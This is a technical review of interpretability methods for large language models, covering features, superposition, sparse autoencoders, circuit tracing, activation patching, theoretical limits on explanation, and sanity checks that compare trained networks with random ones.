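# What interpretability methods can and cannot explain about large neural networks

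## What do interpretability methods try to explain, and how?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of trained neural networks to find out why they behave as they do. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and produce text one small piece at a time. Nobody writes down the procedure by which such a model picks the next piece. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose an architecture, a body of text and an objective, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of weights until the model predicts the text well.

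A developer can print out every weight and intermediate result in a model, but these don't amount to a description of the computation that a person can follow. Testing the model from outside doesn't provide one either, because two models can compute the same answers differently. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, is given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this prompt to introduce a method for distinguishing the two possibilities. Other methods give quite different kinds of explanation for the same answer.

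Efforts to interpret neural networks are older than language models. A survey by Barez and colleagues traces this history through earlier work on image and text models. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and saw edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues inspected single neurons in a text model by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. The term "mechanistic interpretability" came into use afterwards. Barez and colleagues define it as work that examines a model's internals and makes causal claims about them.

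### From prompt to output

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. There is one such vector for every token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two components: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. If h(ℓ) stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then

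m = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = m + MLP(m)

The embedding of "is", the last token of the Dallas prompt, contains no information about Dallas or capitals. In the attention step, the model computes a query vector for "is", and a key vector and a value vector for every token up to and including it. An attention head compares the query with each key, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted sum of the values, and adds the result (after one more matrix multiplication) to the residual stream at "is". Several heads do this in parallel in each layer. Information from "Dallas" or "capital" can reach the final position only through attention.

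The MLP then multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector and applies a nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of this longer vector are the neurons. A second matrix multiplication returns the vector to its original length. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at "is" by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A final function converts the scores into probabilities, and "Austin" has the highest.

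Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP components wrote. This makes transformers fairly easy to break down, because an analyst can credit part of a score to a single component. However, real models also rescale the stream between components, which analysts usually handle by treating the scaling factor as a constant for the given input. What each component writes also depends on what earlier components wrote, so the sum shows what each component contributed but not why.

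### Features, superposition and interference

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at some internal point while processing an input. The residual stream at the token "is" after the tenth layer is one activation, and the neuron values in the tenth MLP are another. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one neuron at a time. Researchers therefore study features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. Most methods assume that a feature is a direction in activation space.

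That assumption has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state it as an approximate equation for an activation h:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. If "is in French" is a feature, then two inputs that differ mainly in whether they are in French should have activations that differ mainly along one direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. They find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces in activation space. They treat linearity as a useful approximation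 that holds in some settings.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. Interference is the price: the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another because their directions overlap. To read the strength of feature j, one projects the activation onto its direction. If all directions have length one, the result is

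vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), with the sum running over every feature i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with feature j. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values recovers the correct activations. If the first and second are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Discarding the negative value still identifies the right features but gives them half their true strength.

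In a large model, small overlaps between feature directions can add up. Suppose a feature is absent, and forty other features of strength 1 each overlap with its direction by 0.05. The reading is then 2, twice what the feature would give if it were present at strength 1 with no interference. Stevinson and colleagues explain that sparsity normally limits this interference, since most features are inactive on any natural input. They also propose that someone can deliberately craft inputs whose interference adds up, which would make superposition one cause of fragility.

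Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in real language models. Stevinson and colleagues call it the norm because a model like Llama 3 8B has to distinguish over 128,000 output tokens with 4,096 dimensions. The output directions therefore cannot all be at right angles, but we can't infer from this how the model stores its intermediate concepts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons, the usual evidence for it, can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

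### The tools and what each one returns

**Feature attribution** is the oldest family in common use. "Feature" here means a part of the input. The analyst chooses an input and one of the model's output scores, and the method assigns a number to each token. One way to compute these numbers is to measure how fast the output score changes as each token's embedding changes. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" and "capital" might get high numbers and "Fact" a low one. (This result is an illustration, as are the ones for probes and for text below.) Such a result is evidence of which words the answer is sensitive to, but a model that had memorised the sentence could produce the same numbers as one that first identified the state as Texas.

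A **probe** is a small classifier trained to detect a property of the input from activations. The analyst collects activations for many inputs, labels each input with the property, and fits a function that predicts the label from the activation. In the simplest case, the function is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. In the running example, the inputs could be sentences that mention American cities, and the labels could be the states those cities are in. Given the activation from the Dallas prompt, the probe might return "Texas". This would show that the information is present at that layer in a form the probe can decode, but not that later layers use it, since a network can carry information that goes unused.

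Probes need a list of properties in advance. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does not. It is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary:

z = φ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the activation, z is a much longer list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The columns of the matrix D are the feature directions, and φ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The sum stands in for the number of active features, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Some variants skip the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

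A **transcoder** has the same form as an SAE, but it must reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for a step of computation, while an SAE's features describe a state. A person or another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts on which the feature is most active. On the Dallas prompt, the analyst gets a short list of active features with labels like "Texas" and "capital". This supports the claim that a sum of those dictionary entries approximates the activation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) stresses that interpretations of this kind describe a stand-in for the model, and that they apply to the model itself only as far as the two compute the same thing.

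A list of features does not show how one leads to another. For that, researchers look for a **circuit**, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The parts may be whole attention heads and MLPs or single features. An **attribution graph** is the feature-level version for one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it in stages:

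1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They swap these features in for the MLPs. The result is a replacement model, a copy of a model in which some components give way to more readable imitations.
3. For the prompt under study they hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values from the original run. They also add an error term wherever the imitation falls short. The copy now reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly.
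4. They compute an edge between every pair of connected features, equal to the strength of the source feature times a weight that sums all the direct linear paths from source to target. The edges into a feature add up to its input before thresholding.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped the surviving features by hand to make a readable diagram. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" and "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route. On the opening question of whether the model goes through Texas or relies on memory, this evidence suggests that it does both. By construction, the method accounts for the information that attention moved between positions but not for why attention moved it. The error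 terms also have no interpretation. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses about the original model.

**Activation patching** tests such hypotheses by replacing an activation from one run with that from another. The analyst chooses some components S and a measure M of the output, for instance the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento", and computes

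effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

The replacement can come from a related prompt, such as the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, or it can be zero or the average activation. Lindsey and colleagues did a version of this with features. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" group and switched on the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". **Steering** is similar to patching, but it adds a chosen direction v to an activation instead of replacing it, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. Both methods support the causal claim that changing this part of the state changes the output in this way.

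The last family of methods **translates activations into text**. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped there, to produce a ranking of tokens. "Texas" might rank high halfway through the model's processing of the Dallas prompt. Other methods insert the activation into a language model, which describes it in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the describing model so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description might be that the text is about to name the capital of Texas. It supports a claim about what the activation contains, but a fluent describing model can add plausible details that aren't in the activation.

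### Correlational and causal evidence

Probes, SAE labels and text descriptions are correlational. They show that an internal state occurs together with some property, but they would look the same if the rest of the network ignored that state. Patching and steering are causal, because the analyst changes something and observes the effect. Gradient scores and attribution graphs fall in between. A gradient score describes the effect of a small change to the input, but it doesn't show the steps that follow. The edges of an attribution graph describe causal effects in the replacement model, but they are guesses about the original model until someone intervenes on it.

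Causal experiments can test whether components are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse. A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the analyst overwrites everything else with reference values. Both kinds of result need careful interpretation. For example, a model with a shortcut that bypasses "Texas" might still answer "Austin" after losing its "Texas" features, so an unchanged answer would not prove that those features were unused.

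The results of patching also depend on the replacement. Patching from the Oakland prompt exposes only what differs between Texas and California, so it misses what the two prompts share, such as the fact that both call for a capital city. A direction that steers a model towards some behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses to produce it, because steering may affect several features at once or work through an unintended path.

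### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Everyone in the field wants it, and different groups measure different things under the name:

- For methods that score components, Barez and colleagues correlate the scores with the measured effects of intervening on those components.
- Researchers who work on circuits often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient.
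- Ameisen and colleagues perturb the replacement model and the original in the same way and compare the responses. They need this test because their copy reproduces the original's activations on the chosen prompt by design, which leaves open whether it gets there by the same mechanism.
- Ladner and Althoff look for the worst case. They bound the largest gap between a stand-in and the part it imitates over a whole set of reworded inputs.

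An explanation can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another, so a claim that it is faithful means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

Completeness is the degree to which an explanation includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. The two-step explanation of the Dallas example could be faithful about the steps it includes and still be incomplete, because it omits the shortcut. For methods that reconstruct a layer's activations, a common measure is how much of the layer's contribution to performance the reconstruction preserves. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 when the analyst blanks out a layer, and is 2.4 when the analyst uses the reconstruction instead. Blanking out the layer adds 4.0 points of error, and the reconstruction recovers 3.6 of them, or 90%.

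Identifiability means that the available evidence determines a single explanation. For SAEs, this would mean that if the activations really are sparse sums of some true set of features, training finds that set, apart from the features' order and scale. The three directions in a plane show how this can fail. They sum to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 therefore give the same activation as strengths of 3, 2 and 2. The only reason to prefer the first set is the assumption that few features are active, which the activation itself cannot confirm. Classical results guarantee a unique answer when the directions are close to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think that language models probably violate that condition.

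### One output, one behaviour, new inputs

How much of this an explanation needs depends on its purpose. The most modest aim is to explain one output, such as why a model wrote "Austin" after a particular prompt. An attribution graph is a tool for this, but it applies only to a single prompt because the fixed attention patterns and error terms that make it exact change with the wording.

Explaining a behaviour is harder because the analyst must first define it, which in practice means collecting a set of prompts that exercise it. One much-studied set has sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The analyst then averages each component's effect over the set and keeps the components that matter across it. The resulting explanation describes the behaviour as the set represents it. It can miss a component that matters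 only for rare phrasings, because that component's average effect may be small.

Predicting behaviour on new inputs is the most demanding aim, and it matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs when they have the explanation than when they do not. The comparison is essential because anyone who knows American geography can predict "Austin" without knowing anything about the model's internals. By this measure, a circuit for state capitals is useful only where common sense would lead people to predict the wrong answer, such as when a city name occurs in several states or the model has learned a capital wrongly.

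## Can a large model have an explanation that is both short and complete?

An explanation would be complete in the strongest sense if it let people predict a model's output on every possible prompt. Any model with published weights already has such an explanation in the weights and the code that runs them, but nobody can read it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading English day and night at the average speed of 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the whole model would take 14 years. Memorising it would be even harder, since the world record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

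Suzuki and Wang then consider whether a much shorter text could do the same job. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour. They conclude that complete faithfulness is usually the one to give up.

### The theorem and its proof

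The theorem measures performance by perplexity. If a model gives the correct output y a probability of Q(y|x) on input x, its perplexity on that input is 1/Q(y|x). The base-2 logarithm of this number is the log perplexity, measured in bits. A model that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a log perplexity of 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has a log perplexity of 0.

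Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of the environment using Kolmogorov complexity, written C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The string "01" repeated a million times has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings of random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

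A completely faithful explanation is a text e from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every output, to any precision. This rules out a mere label such as "model 17", which picks out one model but doesn't let anyone calculate what it does. The theorem replaces interpretability with length. Writing |e| for the length of the explanation in bits, it states that

average of −log Q(y|x) + average of |e| ≥ average of C(y|x) − small terms

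The averages are over real pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The small terms are a constant, which is the same for every model, and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length. The explanation may differ from prompt to prompt, so the result also covers explanations of what a model does on a single prompt.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation and wants to store one output, y. The explanation gives the probability of every possible output, so they can list the outputs in a fixed order and divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each with a length equal to its output's probability. They then store y as a binary fraction that falls inside its segment. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, does this in at most −log Q(y|x) + 4 bits. A short decoder can read the explanation, rebuild the segments, find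 the one that contains the fraction and print y. The decoder, the explanation and the fraction together form a program that prints y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

The theorem is most restrictive for models that store many unrelated facts. For example, a model might answer a million questions correctly and with certainty, where each answer takes ten bits to specify and no rule connects them. If we treat the questions as one long input, the complexity of the answers is about ten million bits and the log perplexity is zero. Any complete explanation must then be about ten million bits long, because it has to contain the answers.

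### How much the theorem rules out

An explanation's length is a reasonable proxy for its interpretability if a person has to take in the whole explanation. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long text can be easy to understand when it is regular, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem also rules out. A stronger objection seems to be that a person may only need part of an explanation at a time. Engineers find faults in a large operating system by reading the relevant code, though none of them has read all of it, and a long explanation with a good index might be useful in the same way. Shortness also isn't enough for interpretability, since a very short program can take an impractical amount of time to run. The theorem ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation.

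By the inequality, the explanation must be at least as long as the complexity of the outputs minus the log perplexity. This bound can't be large for a single prompt, because a program can always print an output by containing it. The complexity of an output therefore never exceeds its length by more than a constant. For a prompt with a 500-word answer, the theorem never requires an explanation of more than about 500 words. Getting a larger bound requires combining many prompts, as in the example of the million questions.

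Even then, log perplexity may account for most of the complexity. Suppose a model reads a prompt and gives each of the next 100 tokens a probability of 1/8. Its log perplexity is 300 bits. If the shortest program that prints those tokens from the prompt is 310 bits long, the theorem only requires the explanation to be at least about 10 bits long. Writers have many choices in ordinary text, and the resulting unpredictability, or entropy, raises log perplexity and complexity equally. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if entropy replaces complexity, the inequality gives no information about the explanation's length. They prove that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, but their example is an environment where one incompressible string always occurs, so it shows that the bound is sometimes large, but not whether it is large for English. The coding argument also limits how large the bound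 can be. Applied to the true distribution of outputs instead of the model's, it shows that complexity can exceed entropy by at most the length of the shortest description of that distribution.

Suzuki and Wang say that calculating the complexity of a realistic environment is practically impossible. They hypothesize that language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, and point out that text generation was poor until large models arrived. The hypothesis is plausible, since large models store many facts that no rule predicts, and a complete explanation of one would probably fill many books. But the theorem doesn't give a number for the explanation's length or show that it must be nearly as long as the weights.

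The theorem sets no minimum length for partial explanations, such as the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, which describes a few steps behind one answer. It also sets no minimum for explanations that may be wrong by 1%, a case that Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. One of their results suggests that allowing a small error can make an explanation much shorter. They start with a simple distribution over outputs and move a tiny amount of probability to an output that is very hard to describe. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that output, but a model that ignores the change predicts almost as well and has a short explanation.

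A short stand-in that generates text is also a model, so the same inequality applies to it, and in a complex enough environment it must predict worse than the large model it replaces. Suzuki and Wang accept such stand-ins where people can tolerate the loss. Otherwise, they recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations will stay incomplete.

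### Impossibility results for feature attribution

Feature attribution gives partial explanations of this kind, since it returns one score for each part of the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that people cannot always use these scores to answer the questions they compute them for. Its theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-zero input or the training data. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

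Two models with a single input feature show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1.

- Model A outputs x.
- Model B outputs 3x when x is at most 0.5, and 2 − x when x is larger.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete attribution must give the feature a score of 1 in each. But if the feature rises from 1 to 1.2, model A's output rises to 1.2 and model B's falls to 0.8. If the feature were an applicant's income and the output a loan score, the applicant would need opposite advice under the two models, even though the attributions are the same.

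Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, provided the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks are, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest. We can get such a model by bending the function farther from the input until the sum comes out right, as in model B's steep climb before 0.5. Suppose a user looks at the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The user's success rates on the least favourable rising model and the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves.

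This is a worst-case result, and training might produce models that are better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the score is still wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and measured how the output responded. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods based on local behaviour, including plain gradients, did much better on some tables but were near chance on images. The limit therefore applies in practice to small networks and these two questions, but the experiments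 included no language models.

The theorems leave several options open. Gradients correctly describe very small changes, and all the common methods work on linear models. Another option is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a formula for the number of runs needed. If the output can't change faster than the input, the formula implies that about five runs can detect, with over 90% probability, that a 5% change in one feature moves the output by more than 1%. For ten features that may vary together, they put the number at roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. Scoring features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on models that attribute their own outputs to groups of features, proves that ordinary scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result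 for group scores.

### The computational cost of finding circuits

Activation patching avoids the weakness of attribution scores because the analyst changes the model's state and observes the result. But an analyst looking for a circuit also has to choose which components to test together, and a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigate whether an algorithm could avoid most of this search.

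Their basic problem is to take a multi-layer perceptron, one input and a size limit, and find a set of neurons within that limit that produces the full network's output for that input on its own. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard if the network is shallow, if the circuit may be a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one, or if the algorithm only has to succeed with high probability.

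The problem gets harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. With a single input, an analyst can check a proposed circuit by running it once. With all inputs, even the check may require an enormous search. Adolfi and colleagues obtained these results for some of the main tasks:

| Task | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that is sufficient on its own | NP-complete | Harder (complete for a class above NP) |
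| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that controls the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it can't do without | Efficient | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Efficient | Open |

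In the efficient circuit task, the analyst accepts a circuit that may contain many unnecessary neurons. The analyst starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the final removal are enough to preserve the output, and at least one of them, the last one removed, is needed. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They also note that the NP-complete tasks can be translated into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist, and that these solvers often work well even though the tasks are hard in the worst case.

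Real circuit searches mostly resemble the efficient task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC runs too fast to be solving the hard problems, and that it gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why such circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

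Trained networks may be structured in a way that makes the search easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. *MechRL* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It describes an agent that learned to remove connections from a model while preserving its behaviour. One fixed version of the agent found faithful circuits for twelve training behaviours and for others it had not been trained on. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because nothing guarantees that the agent's circuits are the smallest or that they hold on every input. A short period of further training produced far smaller circuits than training from scratch, so the size of a circuit depends heavily on the search that found it. There may also be more than one circuit to find, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different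 circuits for the same computation.

Guarantees are possible for narrower claims. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that uses formal verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs near the tested ones, which no finite set of test prompts can do, but not inputs further away.

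## How can we tell an explanation from an artefact of the method?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis of the scans. They found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar failure in AI research, in which an interpretability method produces an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. This is easy to check for in neural networks, because researchers can run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

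### Networks that have learned nothing

An early case involved saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its attribution score. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these maps still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. A map that picks out the outline of a bird may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph rather than how the classifier recognises birds.

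Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which probes read sentiment from BERT, an early transformer, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. The activations of a random network still carry information about its input. If a review contains "terrible", its activations differ from those of a review without the word, and a probe can learn to detect the difference.

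The trained models did better in two other tests in the same work. Probes for grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, scored higher on BERT's middle layers than on those of the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places reached an R² of about 0.45 (1 is perfect prediction) from the token embeddings alone. Random layers on top of the same embeddings lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model seems to build up some representation of geography, but much of the probe's score comes from the embeddings.

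In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. A language model then labelled each SAE feature and used the label to judge which tokens in other texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these judgements is the automated interpretability score. For the larger models, SAEs trained on the random copies scored about as well as those trained on the original models. The scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

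Language is sparse, in that any one word or topic is absent from most passages, and this may be why SAEs find meaningful-looking features even in random networks. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists their strengths, a random weight matrix W turns it into (WD)z, which has the same few strengths along new directions. An SAE may recover z from either the input or the output, and its features will look meaningful because the words they track are meaningful. Real layers are not simple matrix multiplications, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks with nonlinear functions also preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

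SAE features from trained models differ from those of random ones, although the usual interpretability scores don't measure the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random copies, because most of their features responded to only one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports that SAEs from a random Pythia-70m resemble those from the trained model less than the trained model's SAEs resemble one another. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, but these differences are evidence that SAEs find some.

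In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. In their headline comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs; 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with single features; and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

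These near-ties are less damaging than they look. The closest match came from SAEs whose feature directions started out random but could rotate by up to 37 degrees during training, which keeps their cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but this rotation can bring a feature to a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting direction, so training can still change the feature substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The frozen directions still detected concepts as well as trained ones in some settings, probably because a dictionary this large will contain some features that correlate with any given concept.

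### Many explanations for one network

Even on a trained network, a method may return one explanation out of many that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to count them. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two input bits is 1. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what was left, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

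They then looked for the logic gate that each neuron in a circuit might represent. This requires choosing a cut-off that divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and often more than one cut-off works. For example, a neuron that adds two bits has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off of 0.5 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

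Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. The test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the analyst replaces the activations that supposedly hold a variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

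As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The same effect might reduce the number in language models, whose components have to serve many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, and a full count for a language model is not feasible.

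Backup pathways are one source of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both all give the right output for every input. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between the first two, which are the same size. Further interventions can distinguish all three. If the analyst sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both.

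Some researchers take the pragmatic view that the number of explanations doesn't matter if each one supports good predictions and control. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only if the rival explanations make the same predictions in every situation where people will use them. The two one-neuron circuits make the same predictions on every normal input, but their predictions differ when someone interferes with A or B, as a developer would to edit or steer a model.

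### Dictionaries that depend on the training run

SAEs face the same difficulty, because a good reconstruction of the activations doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. They made up 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, generated activations from about 20 active features at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features on the results. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so SAEs can find the true features under favourable conditions.

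Nobody has a list of true features for a real model, but researchers can train two SAEs from different random starting weights and compare the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues cite this among several reports that SAEs are highly sensitive to their starting weights. A feature found in only one run may be real but missed in the other, or it may be an accident of training, and its label looks equally convincing either way. A feature found in both runs is a better candidate for a real one, although it could still reflect the structure of the text, as in the random networks.

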